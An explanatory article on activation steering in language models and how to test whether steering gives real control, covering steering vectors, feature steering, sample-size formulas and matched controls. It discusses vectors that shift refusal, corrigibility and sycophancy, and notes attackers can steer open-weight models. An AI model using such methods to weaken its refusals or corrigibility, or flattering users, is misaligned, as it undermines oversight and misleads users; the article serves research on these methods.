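# Steerability and controllability: how to judge whether changing a model's internals gives control over its outputs

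## What steering a model means and what control adds

Steering a language model means changing its internals in order to change what it writes. Researchers alter the numbers the model computes as it processes text, or the stored numbers it uses to compute them, rather than rewording the request. They have used steering to make models more or less flattering, more honest, more cheerful, or more likely to refuse a request. Papers often describe the result as control, but control requires more than changing the output in the intended direction. Someone who controls a model's output can also predict the result, keep it within limits, undo it, and rely on it for inputs that nobody has tried yet.

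### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes a text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers (a vector), pass the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), and convert the final vector into the probabilities. The numbers computed along the way, called activations, change with the text, while the weights, which are the numbers learned in training, stay fixed.

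A transformer layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. It holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, and what one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it. Steering depends on this, since anyone who runs the model can add a vector of their own halfway through the layers, and the later layers will process it along with the rest.

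### One steering vector, step by step

The standard steering method is Contrastive Activation Addition. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tried it on two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat. One of their seven target behaviours was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says.

They began with multiple-choice questions that have two answers, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. Each question gives a pair of texts, identical except for the last letter, "A" or "B". They ran both texts through the model, recorded the residual stream at that letter in one chosen layer, and subtracted one record from the other. Then they averaged the differences over all the pairs:

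$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n)\in D}\big[a_L(p,c_p)-a_L(p,c_n)\big]$$

Here v is the steering vector, D the set of questions, p a question, c_p the answer that shows the behaviour, c_n the answer that shows the opposite, and a_L the activations at layer L.

In an invented example with two numbers per activation, the first pair gives (5, 2) with the behaviour and (3, 1) without it, a difference of (2, 1). The second pair gives (4, 0) and (2, 1), a difference of (2, −1). Averaging the differences gives (2, 0), which keeps what the pairs share and cancels what is specific to each question. If "A" were the sycophantic answer to every question, the vector would partly encode the letter "A", so later users of the method shuffle which letter goes with which answer.

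To steer, the researcher adds the vector, times a coefficient, to the same layer at every token after the user's prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where h is the residual stream and α is the strength. A positive α should give more of the behaviour, a negative α less. Panickssery and colleagues told Llama 2 7B that people should eat only dessert at every meal, and asked what it thought. With the sycophancy vector added at strength 2 in layer 13, the model called this a great idea. At strength −2 it declined to recommend such a diet and mentioned sugar, calories and fat.

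One pair of answers is weak evidence, and the averages are more mixed. On 50 held-out questions, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the answer showing corrigibility (willingness to accept changes from its developers) an average probability of 0.45 at strength −1, 0.57 with no steering and 0.83 at +1. For sycophancy, the figures were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector slightly lowered a score it should have raised. With 50 questions, a gap of 0.03 may be noise, and layer 13 was not quite the best layer for that model. Still, the same method at the same strength moved corrigibility much further in the intended direction than it moved sycophancy.

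### Ablation, features and weight edits

Ablation removes part of an activation instead of adding to it. The researcher chooses a direction r (a vector of length one) and subtracts the activation's projection onto it, so that an activation a becomes a − (a·r)r. The amount subtracted varies with the text, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount everywhere. Researchers can also ablate a whole component of the model by setting its output to zero or to its average.

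A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The largest had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as brain science, transit infrastructure or the Golden Gate Bridge. The weighted sum is approximate (it accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations), so the features leave out some of what the model computes. Steering with a feature means turning its weight in the sum up or down.

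Weight edits change the model's stored numbers, most often through further training, known as fine-tuning, and last until someone restores the old weights. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the same questions they had used for their steering vectors. Fine-tuning worked on held-out multiple-choice questions, but for sycophancy it did not carry over to free-form answers, which the steering vector did affect. Combining the two methods sometimes gave odd results. For example, adding the refusal vector on top of fine-tuning made the model refuse less.

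The best-known example of strong steering is from May 2024, when Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and let the public talk to the modified model for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It answered a request for a love story with one about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day, and it was likely to name the bridge when asked what it imagined it looked like. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

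Anthropic described the intervention as a "precise, surgical change", which is a fair description of where the change took place but not of the outputs. Most replies turned to the bridge even when the question had nothing to do with it, and Anthropic warned users that the model's behaviour could be unexpected and even jarring. The demo is convincing evidence that the feature affects what the model writes, but it gave users no way to ask for one mention of the bridge per reply and get one.

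### What control adds

Steering a model means changing its internals so that its outputs shift in an intended direction. Control also requires that the size of the shift is predictable, that the outputs stay within set limits, that the change can be reversed, and that all this holds across different inputs. Pushing a heavy wardrobe across a thick carpet gives direction without control. The wardrobe moves left when pushed left, but it sticks and then lurches by an amount that depends on how worn the carpet is under each foot. It may hit the wall, and a push from the other side won't return it to its old place.

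Steerability is the degree to which an intervention shifts a model's outputs in the intended direction. Controllability is the degree to which an intervention brings those outputs to a specified result predictably, reversibly, within stated limits, and across a stated population of inputs.

*Predictability* means that someone can say, before running the model, roughly what a given steering strength will produce. This is difficult with a fixed steering vector because, as Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, it takes no account of how much of the behaviour is already present. A model that was about to refuse and one that was about to comply receive the same addition, so they may end up with different levels of refusal.

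*Bounds* are limits, fixed in advance, on how far the target behaviour may go and how much else may change. Without them, a ruined output can count as a success because it shows the target behaviour. In a comparison of methods in *Steerable by Design* (2026), a mean-difference vector on a small Pythia model had a respectable concept score of 1.11, but scored only 0.15 for instruction-following and 0.03 for fluency. The steered text contained the concept but was otherwise nearly useless. The paper's own method, on another model, scored 1.79 for instruction-following and 0.97 for fluency. Overdrive is steering strength past the point where the behaviour stops growing or the text begins to break down.

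*Reversibility* means that when the intervention ends, the model behaves as it would on the same inputs without any intervention. Activation steering is easier to reverse than fine-tuning because it doesn't change the weights. But text the model wrote under steering stays in the conversation and can still influence later replies.

*Reliability across inputs* means that the effect holds for the particular questions people will ask, not only on average. Published results are weakest on this point. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran Contrastive Activation Addition on 36 sets of questions and found a positive average effect. But the vector pushed the model away from the intended answer on about a third of individual questions, and on half of the questions in the worst set.

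An intervention can have a real effect and still give no control. *Representation Without Control* (2026) steered a Gemma model along a direction meant to distinguish settled gambling results from ones still open, and asked the model to say which was which. Strong steering one way raised the share of "settled" answers from 14.0 per cent to 19.8 per cent, and equally strong steering the other way lowered it to 12.0 per cent. Accuracy stayed close to chance throughout. The paper judged the shift "too small and asymmetric to constitute usable behavioral control", which seems right, though a duplicated instruction in the prompts makes the exact figures less certain.

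Steering that works well on a broad target can fail on a narrow one. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested targets at three increasing levels of detail, such as enthusiasm, celebratory emphasis and the word "hooray". They scored replies from 0 to 4, combining success on the target with instruction-following and fluency. On Gemma-2-9B, the mean-difference vector scored 2.76 on the general targets and 0.07 on the exact ones. A trained vector dropped less, from 2.94 to 1.72, so the larger drop is not an inherent limit of steering activations. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt scored around 3 at every level. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports compatible results from other tests, in which steering worked for general dispositions but did badly at precise formatting.

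### The same words in other papers

"Steerability" refers to several different quantities in this literature. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steer at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, record how strongly the model favours the answer that shows the behaviour, and fit a straight line to the results. They define steerability as the slope of that line. A steep upward slope means high steerability, and a downward slope means the vector weakens the model's preference for that answer. Braun and colleagues use the word to cover both the size and the reliability of the effect, which they note is broader than Tan's definition.

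*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures steerability as the distance between what a user requested and what the model produced. For example, a user might want a text rewritten to be much harder to read and slightly longer. The request and the rewritten text are placed in a space whose axes are measurable attributes (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, length), and the gap between them is the score. Zero is perfect, so lower scores are better, unlike on Tan's measure. The gap combines miscalibration, which is going too far or not far enough in the requested direction, with side effects, which are movements in directions nobody requested. The largest model tested had a median gap of 0.452, against 0.770 for picking results at random. Chang and colleagues worked with prompts, repeated sampling and fine-tuning, so their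 figures do not apply to steering vectors, though their measure would.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, January 2026) defines steerability as how effectively engineering interventions can change a system's behaviour, and distinguishes two kinds by who is intervening. Authorized steerability is the ability of builders and users to get the behaviour they intend, and unauthorized steerability is the ability of attackers to bring out behaviour the builders have disallowed. Measuring steerability as a slope or a distance leaves out this distinction, which matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because attackers can then use the same methods as the builders.

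The meaning of "control" is no more settled. Xu and colleagues use controllability and steerability almost interchangeably. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) looks back on work from 2019 on an older type of network, where control meant getting a frozen model to produce one desired sentence exactly. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) borrow from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with regulating machines. They list three common assumptions behind methods for controlling models: that some input produces the desired output, that this is possible from any starting point, and that the output follows from the setting of the control. In their tests, mostly with prompts, they found controllability "surprisingly fragile".

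From here on, steerability means how far an intervention shifts outputs in the intended direction, a narrow sense close to Tan's. Controllability means having all four properties together for a specified result. Both are matters of degree. By these definitions, the distance that Chang and colleagues measure belongs under controllability, whatever they call it.

### Why the difference matters in a deployed system

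Steerability is often enough for a researcher who wants to know whether a direction in the activations has anything to do with sycophancy, but not for a company that wants to rely on the vector. Suppose the company runs an assistant that answers questions about diet, and subtracts a sycophancy vector so that the assistant will stop endorsing bad ideas. In testing, the share of replies that endorse a false claim goes down. That share could still have gone up for one group of users, and the assistant could have become evasive or started contradicting users who are right. The figure of one third from Braun and colleagues comes from two-option questions on an old model and may be far too high, or too low, for this assistant. The company can't know any of this without looking at individual cases.

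The strength setting is a risk if nobody knows what effect a given value has. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) compared steering methods on three small models, and one method needed strengths more than 20 times smaller on one model than on the other two. A company that replaced its model but kept the old strength could find that steering has no effect or that its assistant no longer writes usable sentences.

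## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Take again the company whose assistant answers questions about diet. Users often slip a false statement into a question, such as "since sugar from fruit doesn't count, how much juice can I drink?", and the assistant tends to go along with it. The company subtracts a sycophancy vector and announces that steering stops the assistant from agreeing with users' factual errors. (The company, the assistant and all their figures are invented.)

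A testable claim specifies in advance which results would count against it, and that announcement does not. If the assistant still endorses one false statement in ten, the company can reply that it meant "mostly". If the assistant has also begun to contradict users who are right, the company can reply that the announcement didn't cover that case.

### What the claim has to name

A testable claim of control specifies the target result, how that result is measured, which inputs the claim covers, which changes to the model's internals are allowed, and how much error and what side effects are tolerated.

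A claim of control needs a target result stated as a value or a range, such as "at most 5 per cent of replies endorse the error". If the target is only a direction, such as "less agreement with errors", the claim is one of steerability.

The readout turns each reply into a score, and different readouts can score the same reply differently. A search for the words "you're right" would miss the reply "many people find that works for them", which a human reader would probably count as an endorsement. Readouts also make errors. A judge model that misses one endorsement in five turns a true rate of 10 per cent into a measured rate of 8 per cent.

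The population is the set of messages the claim covers and how testers sample from it. The permitted interventions are the vector, the layer, the token positions and the range of strengths. If testers can choose the best strength for each message after reading the replies, they measure the best control steering can achieve, which is more than the company will get from one fixed setting.

Tolerated error is how far and how often the result may miss the target. Tolerated side effects are limits on what else may change, including how much capability may be lost. A target rate alone is too easy to meet, since an assistant that gives the same irrelevant answer to every message never endorses an error. For a similar reason, *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates success on the target together with performance on the underlying task.

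### Reachable sets, controllable sets and calibration

Cheng and colleagues give several of these parts a mathematical form in GenCtrl. They start with a single prompt, x₀, and ask which results any permitted setting can produce from it. These results make up the reachable set:

$$\mathcal{R}(x_0,\mathcal{U},t)=\{\,y:\ \text{some settings } u_0,\dots,u_{t-1}\in\mathcal{U}\ \text{give}\ y_t=y\,\}$$

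Here U is the set of permitted settings, t is the number of turns in the dialogue, and y_t is the readout's score for the reply at turn t. In most of their experiments, a setting is the wording of a request. With a steering vector, a setting would be the vector's strength.

A score between 0 and 1 can take more values than anyone could check, so Cheng and colleagues divide the range into bins. A tolerance of 0.1 gives ten bins. They also disregard any bin whose probability is below a threshold p when the tester draws settings at random. Suppose the permitted steering strengths run from 0 to 0.4, and one result appears only between 0.20 and 0.21. Random draws land in that band 2.5 per cent of the time, so at p = 0.05 the result is disregarded, even if a strength of 0.205 always produces it. A claim therefore has to state how the testers choose strengths as well as which strengths they may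 use.

The controllable set extends the question to many starting prompts. Requiring a result to be reachable from every possible prompt would be very strict, so Cheng and colleagues allow a share α of prompts to fail:

$$\mathcal{C}^{\alpha}_t=\{\,b:\ \mu(b)\ge 1-\alpha\,\}$$

where b is a bin and μ(b) is the share of starting prompts from which it is reachable. In their own illustration, there are four starting prompts and ten possible sentence lengths. If the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from three of the four prompts, those lengths form the controllable set at α = 0.25. It doesn't matter whether the same prompt fails each time.

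Calibration concerns whether the model produces what the user requested, whereas both sets concern what some setting can produce. Cheng and colleagues measure calibration in three ways: whether a higher request gives a higher result (rank correlation), whether the relation is a straight line (linear correlation), and how far the result is from the request on average (mean absolute error). Their clearest case of coverage without calibration comes from two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL. Both could produce images at every level of colour saturation, but the correlation between the level requested and the level obtained was below 0.1.

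"Controllable" in GenCtrl thus means only that the results are available from most starting prompts. Full control also requires calibration, limits on side effects and a way back to the baseline. Availability is worth checking first, because choosing a strength carefully can't produce a result that no permitted strength gives.

### How many samples the test needs

Testers estimate the reachable set by drawing settings at random, running the model, and recording which bins come up. To see how many outputs they need, take a bin that comes up with probability at least p. One output misses it with probability at most 1 − p, and m independent outputs all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. With N bins, the chance of overlooking at least one is at most N(1 − p)^m. Keeping this below a chosen error δ_R, and requiring at least as many outputs as bins, gives

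$$m\ \ge\ \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta_R/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

For 10 bins, p = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.001, the fraction is log(0.0001)/log(0.95), or 179.6, so the tester needs 180 outputs for each starting prompt.

For the controllable set, the tester repeats the procedure with k starting prompts drawn at random and keeps only the bins that came up for all of them. A bin that is reachable from too few prompts may slip through, but the chance of its surviving every round shrinks as (1 − α)^k. To hold the total weight of such false entries below ε, with error δ_C, the tester needs

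$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.1 and both ε and δ_C at 0.05, the number of starting prompts is log(0.0025)/log(0.9), or about 56.9, which rounds up to 57. The whole test takes 57 × 180 = 10,260 samples. If each sample is a dialogue of five turns, the model may have to write more than 50,000 replies.

The confidence in the final answer is lower than either error suggests, because all 57 reachable sets have to be right at once:

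$$(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k = 0.95\times 0.999^{57}\approx 0.90$$

Allowing an error of 0.05 per prompt cuts the outputs per prompt from 180 to 104, but the joint confidence over 57 prompts falls to 5 per cent, because 0.95 to the power of 57 is about 0.054. The estimate might still be right, but the theorem would no longer give a reason to believe it. Reducing the allowed error instead takes relatively little extra sampling. With δ_C at 0.03 and δ_R at 0.0003, the test needs 62 prompts and 204 outputs for each, 12,648 in all, for a joint confidence of 95 per cent.

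Cheng and colleagues checked the formula for m by running the procedure 200 times on Gemma3-4B and comparing the results with 10,000 scored responses. The formula gave 104 outputs, but about 40 would have been enough, so in that setting it overestimated the number needed by a factor of about 2.5.

Testing for rare results or fine distinctions takes many more outputs. Lowering p from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the number needed per prompt from 180 to 9,206. This matters for safety, where the reply people worry about may come up only once in a hundred times. Finer bins also lower p, because the same outputs are spread over more bins. With 100 bins and p at 0.005, the tester needs 2,297 outputs per prompt. The arithmetic is worth redoing for each new test, because the paper's worked example on toxicity lists 2,204 samples as the requirement, while the formula gives 5,073.

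The procedure is also stricter than α suggests. At α = 0.1, a bin reachable from 95 per cent of prompts belongs in the controllable set. But if the other 5 per cent never produce it, the chance that 57 random prompts all do is only about 5 per cent, so the estimate will usually leave it out. Cheng and colleagues write that their estimate has no false negatives, though that seems to hold only for bins reachable from every prompt. Inclusion in the estimate is good evidence that a bin is available, but a missing bin may have failed on a single unusual prompt, so the tester should check how many prompts produced it before calling it uncontrollable.

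### What the tests of formality found

In their main experiment on language models, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) for stories of a given formality, from 0 to 1. They used opening lines of conversation as starting prompts, and a trained classifier scored the formality of each story. After a miss, the model received an automatic message with the requested score, the actual score, and whether the text was too formal or too informal. The request came either on its own or after five example texts with their scores.

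Without examples, none of the three models covered the whole range within five turns, and all leaned towards formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen3-4B was also the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09.

Larger models did better, though not by enough to make them dependable. Cheng and colleagues ran Qwen models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights, without examples, and the largest still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Picking formality scores at random would give an error of about 0.33. (The paper gives the length of these dialogues as five turns in one place and one turn in another, which makes the result harder to interpret.)

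Feedback did not reliably bring the models closer to the target, either. Many dialogues overshot, swinging from too informal to too formal or back, although the model had both numbers. In one logged dialogue, the target was 96.31 per cent formality. Qwen3-4B's first four replies scored between 99.62 and 99.72, and its later attempts were small variations on "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once." All of those replies succeed with a tolerance of 10 points and fail with a tolerance of 2. Whether they support a claim of control therefore depends on the tolerance, which many such claims leave out.

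A model's results on one readout were a poor guide to its results on another. Qwen3-4B covered the full range of formality but only 7 per cent of the range of average word length. Gemma3-4B covered the full range of formality and 61 per cent of the range of word length, but fell short when asked for odd or even numbers.

All of these experiments used prompts. The framework also allows internal interventions, and Cheng and colleagues name activation steering as one possible control input, but their results are not evidence about how well any steering vector works. The guarantees hold only for the model, the way of drawing settings, the readout and the distribution of starting prompts that were tested, so changing any of these requires a new test. Because the method treats the model as a black box, it can show that an outcome is unreachable but not why.

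### Separating miscalibration from side effects

Cheng and colleagues mostly tested one attribute at a time, and a model can hit its target on one attribute while drifting on others. The gap that Chang and colleagues measure between request and result combines both kinds of error, and they also score each kind separately. In their space of attributes, call the original text z₀, the requested result z* and the text obtained ẑ. The gap between z* and ẑ is the steering error. One part of it lies along the line from z₀ to z*, which is the direction of the request, and the other part lies at right angles to that line:

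$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{\text{error along the request}}{\lVert z^*-z_0\rVert}\qquad \text{orthogonality}=\frac{\text{error at right angles}}{\lVert \hat z-z_0\rVert}$$

Miscalibration is measured relative to the requested movement, while orthogonality, the measure of side effects, is relative to the actual movement. Zero is the best score for both.

Suppose a text starts at 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality, and a user wants the difficulty raised to 0.7 and the formality left alone. The model returns a text at 0.6 for difficulty and 0.7 for formality. Difficulty fell 0.1 short of the requested 0.4 increase, so miscalibration is 0.25. Formality moved 0.3, out of a total movement of 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.71. A score for reading difficulty alone would show that the model made three-quarters of the requested change, but not that it also made the text much more formal.

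Real models show much the same pattern. Chang and colleagues tested 64 texts with 32 goals each. Between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.455. Side effects barely improved with size, and the best Llama model still had a median orthogonality of 0.718. The wording of the requests may explain some of the miscalibration, since "slightly" and "much" have no exact size, but it doesn't explain the side effects.

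Some of these side effects come from attributes that tend to change together. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B also made it more formal. Its steering error was 0.404 when it was asked to change difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it was asked to change them in opposite directions. A test that used only same-direction requests would have missed this difference.

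The models could produce better rewrites, but they seldom did so on the first try. When Chang and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter model write four versions and kept the one with the lowest error, its median error fell to 0.404, below the 0.429 that the much stronger GPT-4.1 got with one attempt. In GenCtrl's terms, good rewrites were often reachable, but the model was not well calibrated.

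In a simpler test with two attributes, fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on the full steering error cut its average miscalibration from 0.986 to 0.294, but orthogonality, the measure of side effects, rose slightly from 0.147 to 0.160 (lower is better). Rewarding the model only for avoiding side effects reduced orthogonality to 0.025 but raised miscalibration to 1.463, worse than before training. The two measures need to be interpreted together, partly because a model can score well on side effects by leaving the text unchanged. Before fine-tuning, the model copied the original text in 13.2 per cent of cases.

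The same arithmetic would work for a steering vector, with the unsteered reply as z₀, the reply the company wants as z*, and the steered reply as ẑ. But the score leaves out any side effect that has no axis of its own, and miscalibration as defined here doesn't show whether the model went too far or not far enough. A single distance also lets a small gain on one attribute offset a loss on another. If an assistant gives advice about food, saving a few words should not make up for a wrong answer, so separate limits for each attribute are safer than one combined score.

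### The running example as a testable claim

With all this in place, the company can replace its announcement. It measures strength relative to the average length of the residual-stream vector at the steered layer, and finds that without steering the assistant endorses 30 per cent of users' false statements. Its new claim has these parts:

| Part of the claim | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
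| Target result | The assistant endorses 15 per cent of false statements at strength 0.1 and 5 per cent at strength 0.2. |
| Readout | A judge model labels each reply as correcting, endorsing or avoiding the statement. On 300 replies, its labels match those of human readers at least 95 per cent of the time. |
| Population of inputs | First messages in English with one false statement about food, drawn at random from ten topics in the assistant's logs. The company has used none of them to build or tune the vector. |
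| Permitted interventions | Subtracting the one vector at layer 14, at every token after the user's message, at strength 0.1 or 0.2. |
| Tolerated error | 3 percentage points either way at each strength. At strength 0.2, no single topic goes above 10 per cent. |
| Tolerated side effects | The assistant disputes true statements at most 2 points more often than before, and avoids the question at most 2 points more often. Its score on a fixed set of diet questions falls by at most 1 point. |

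An endorsement rate of 9 per cent at strength 0.2 refutes this claim, even though the rate has fallen by more than two-thirds. A rate of 1 per cent also refutes it, because a company that predicted 5 per cent and got 1 doesn't yet know what its strength setting does. Even if the overall rate is 5 per cent, the claim fails if the assistant still endorses a fifth of false statements about diet in pregnancy.

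The limits determine how much testing the company has to do. With 200 messages, a measured rate of 5 per cent is uncertain by about 3 points either way, which is as large as the whole tolerance. With 200 messages for each of the ten topics, the uncertainty in the overall rate drops to about 1 point, though the rate for any one topic is still imprecise. The company must run those 2,000 messages without steering and again at both strengths, and it needs a separate set of messages with true statements.

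GenCtrl is useful before the main test. Suppose that for one message in ten the assistant endorses the error at every permitted strength. Then no permitted strength can bring the overall rate down to 5 per cent. A GenCtrl check with α = 0.1 could still pass, because it allows a tenth of messages to fail. The company should therefore set α to 0.05 or less, which raises the minimum number of starting messages from 57 to at least 117.

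The company has to set all these numbers before it sees the results. If the test goes badly, it can drop a topic, widen a tolerance or narrow the range of strengths, but then it has made a new claim and needs to test it on new messages.

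## Checking that the chosen direction causes the shift

Suppose the diet assistant endorses fewer false statements after the company subtracts its sycophancy vector. Subtracting the vector may have weakened the assistant's tendency to agree. But a large enough change in almost any direction can make a model vaguer or less coherent, and vague replies contain fewer endorsements. To tell these explanations apart, the company needs matched controls, which are interventions that equal the tested one in some respect, such as size, but lack its intended meaning. If a control lowers the endorsement rate as much as subtracting the vector does, the drop is not evidence that the vector acts on sycophancy.

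### A random direction of equal size

The simplest control is to add a random direction, scaled to the length of the steering vector, at the same layer and tokens. This tests whether any vector of that length would cause the same shift, and often it would not. *Angular Steering* (2025) steers models by rotating their activations within a plane, and rotating within a plane defined by two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models.

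Random directions can also shift the output, though. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had OLMo-3.1-32B write long stories. A second model then listed each story's main events and marked as social those that changed relations between characters. The steering direction came from a classifier trained to predict from the activations whether the next event would be social. At strength 16 (in units of how much the activations usually vary along that direction), adding the direction raised the share of social events by 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.4. A random direction of the same size lowered the share by 6.6 points. Relative to the random direction, adding the chosen direction therefore raised the share by 23.7 points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 17.8.

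Both effects are still large after the correction, so the chosen direction clearly matters. But the other way of steering now looks stronger. The correction is uncertain because Jung and colleagues drew only one random direction, and another might have raised the share.

In their pilot on Gemma-4-31B, adding the social direction at strength 8 lowered the share of social events by 11.7 points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 13.9. The text broke down in 22 of 30 stories when the direction was added and in 29 of 30 when it was subtracted. A tester who had only subtracted the direction could have taken the drop for success, so it is worth also running every vector with its sign reversed. No story broke down when steered with a random direction of the same length, so matching the length did not match how much the steering disturbed the text.

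### A direction built from shuffled labels

A steering vector built from pairs of answers may also pick up the topic, format and phrasing that those pairs share, and a random direction has none of these. For a stricter control, the tester keeps the same pairs but flips a coin for each one to decide which answer counts as showing the behaviour:

$$v_{\text{shuf}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i d_i$$

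Here d_i is the difference in activations for pair i, and ε_i is randomly +1 or −1. If the real vector produces a larger shift than many shuffled ones do, the labels contribute to the effect beyond what the questions and the averaging produce.

Shuffling can leave much of the original vector in place. In the earlier two-number example, the pair differences were (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their average was (2, 0). The four possible sign assignments give averages of (2, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−2, 0), so one reproduces the original vector and another exactly reverses it.

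*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured this overlap for an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Random directions had cosines close to 0 with the real vector, with a standard deviation of 0.014. For shuffled directions the standard deviation was 0.577, and a quarter of them had cosines above 0.5.

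Using more pairs doesn't necessarily help. The shuffled average gets shorter as pairs are added, but the tester then scales it back up, which restores the overlap too. Luo and colleagues derive an approximation for the spread of the cosines:

$$A=\frac{\operatorname{rms}_i(d_i\cdot u)}{\operatorname{rms}_i(\lVert d_i\rVert)}$$

where u is the real vector scaled to length one and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. A is large when most of each pair's difference lies along the average direction. For the vector in Qwen3-14B it was 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Testers can compute it from stored activations without running the model again, and should report it with any result on shuffled controls.

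### Directions that disturb unrelated text equally

Later layers react strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others, which is why two vectors of equal length can do very different amounts of damage. Luo and colleagues therefore match directions on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are identical:

$$\kappa=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{N}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_{v}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

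N is a set of neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour, and p and p_v are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering. For each direction, they searched for the coefficient that put κ between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens. The search used only the neutral prompts, so it could not bias the comparison on the behaviour towards the real vector.

KL matching can set the size of a control that uses any kind of direction. The study applied it to 320 random directions, 320 random directions confined to the eight dimensions in which the activations vary most, and 320 shuffled directions. The real vector moved the anti-sycophancy score by 4.23. The unrestricted random directions moved it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5 per cent as much, so an arbitrary direction could produce a good part of the raw effect.

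No direction from either random group did as well as the real vector, but four shuffled ones did better. The real vector therefore failed the test, with p = 0.016 against a threshold of p < 0.01 that the study had fixed in advance. All four shuffled vectors had cosines of at least 0.80 with the real one, so their better results are weak evidence against it, although Luo and colleagues rightly kept the negative verdict. The real vector also failed a separate test on the questions where it worked worst. A vector can pass the full set of tests, as one for switching from English to French did in two models, though those passes were sensitive to small departures from the statistical assumptions.

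Directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the real vector produced 73 per cent of its effect. Showing that a vector has a larger effect than random directions therefore doesn't show that it is the model's only direction for sycophancy, because many others would produce most of the same effect.

A further experiment paired each of 64 facts with one user who was wrong about it and one who was right. It tested two models with two scoring methods. Steering improved the score with the user who was wrong in all four combinations, but lowered the score with the user who was right in three of them. The vector may simply have made the models more likely to contradict users. Random directions are a poor check for this because they have no particular tendency to make a model contradict people.

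### A vector for a competing target

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) compares a vector with one built the same way for a rival target. The targets are Kantian deontology, in which an act is judged by whether it follows the right rule, and act utilitarianism, in which it is judged by how much good it does for everyone affected. Unlike a neutral instruction, an instruction to reason as a Kantian calls for an ethical framework and specifies which one. A vector built from that contrast contains both differences, but only the second is specific to Kant.

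They built vectors for both frameworks in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using moral dilemmas posed with and without a framework's definition. On eight new dilemmas, a judge model scored every reply for both frameworks. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for using the framework's standard, applying it to the situation and basing the conclusion on it, and the total divided by six is the score. The specificity of the vector for target t on prompt i is

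$$\text{Spec}_i(t)=Y_{it}(v_t)-Y_{it}(v_{\bar t})$$

where Y_it is the score for framework t, v_t is the vector for that framework, and v_t̄ is the vector for its competitor. Suppose the Kantian score is 0.30 without steering and with a random vector, 0.45 with the Kantian vector and 0.43 with the utilitarian one. The Kantian vector beats the random one by 0.15, but its specificity is only 0.02. Xu and Sun average the specificity over both frameworks, because a difference in strength between the two vectors biases the two figures in opposite directions.

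They also set a usefulness rule for each vector on its own target. On average over the dilemmas, the vector must:

- raise the target's score, and the criterion for applying the framework, by at least 1/12 over the unsteered reply;
- exceed matched random vectors by at least 1/24;
- lower factual fidelity and coherence by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a decrease in at most a tenth of replies;
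- raise refusals by no more than 2 percentage points.

Specificity has to reach the same 1/12, which is half a point on the judge's six-point scale. If the upper confidence bound is below 1/12, the test counts the difference as too small to be useful. That is a stronger conclusion than failing to find a difference, which could just mean the test was too small.

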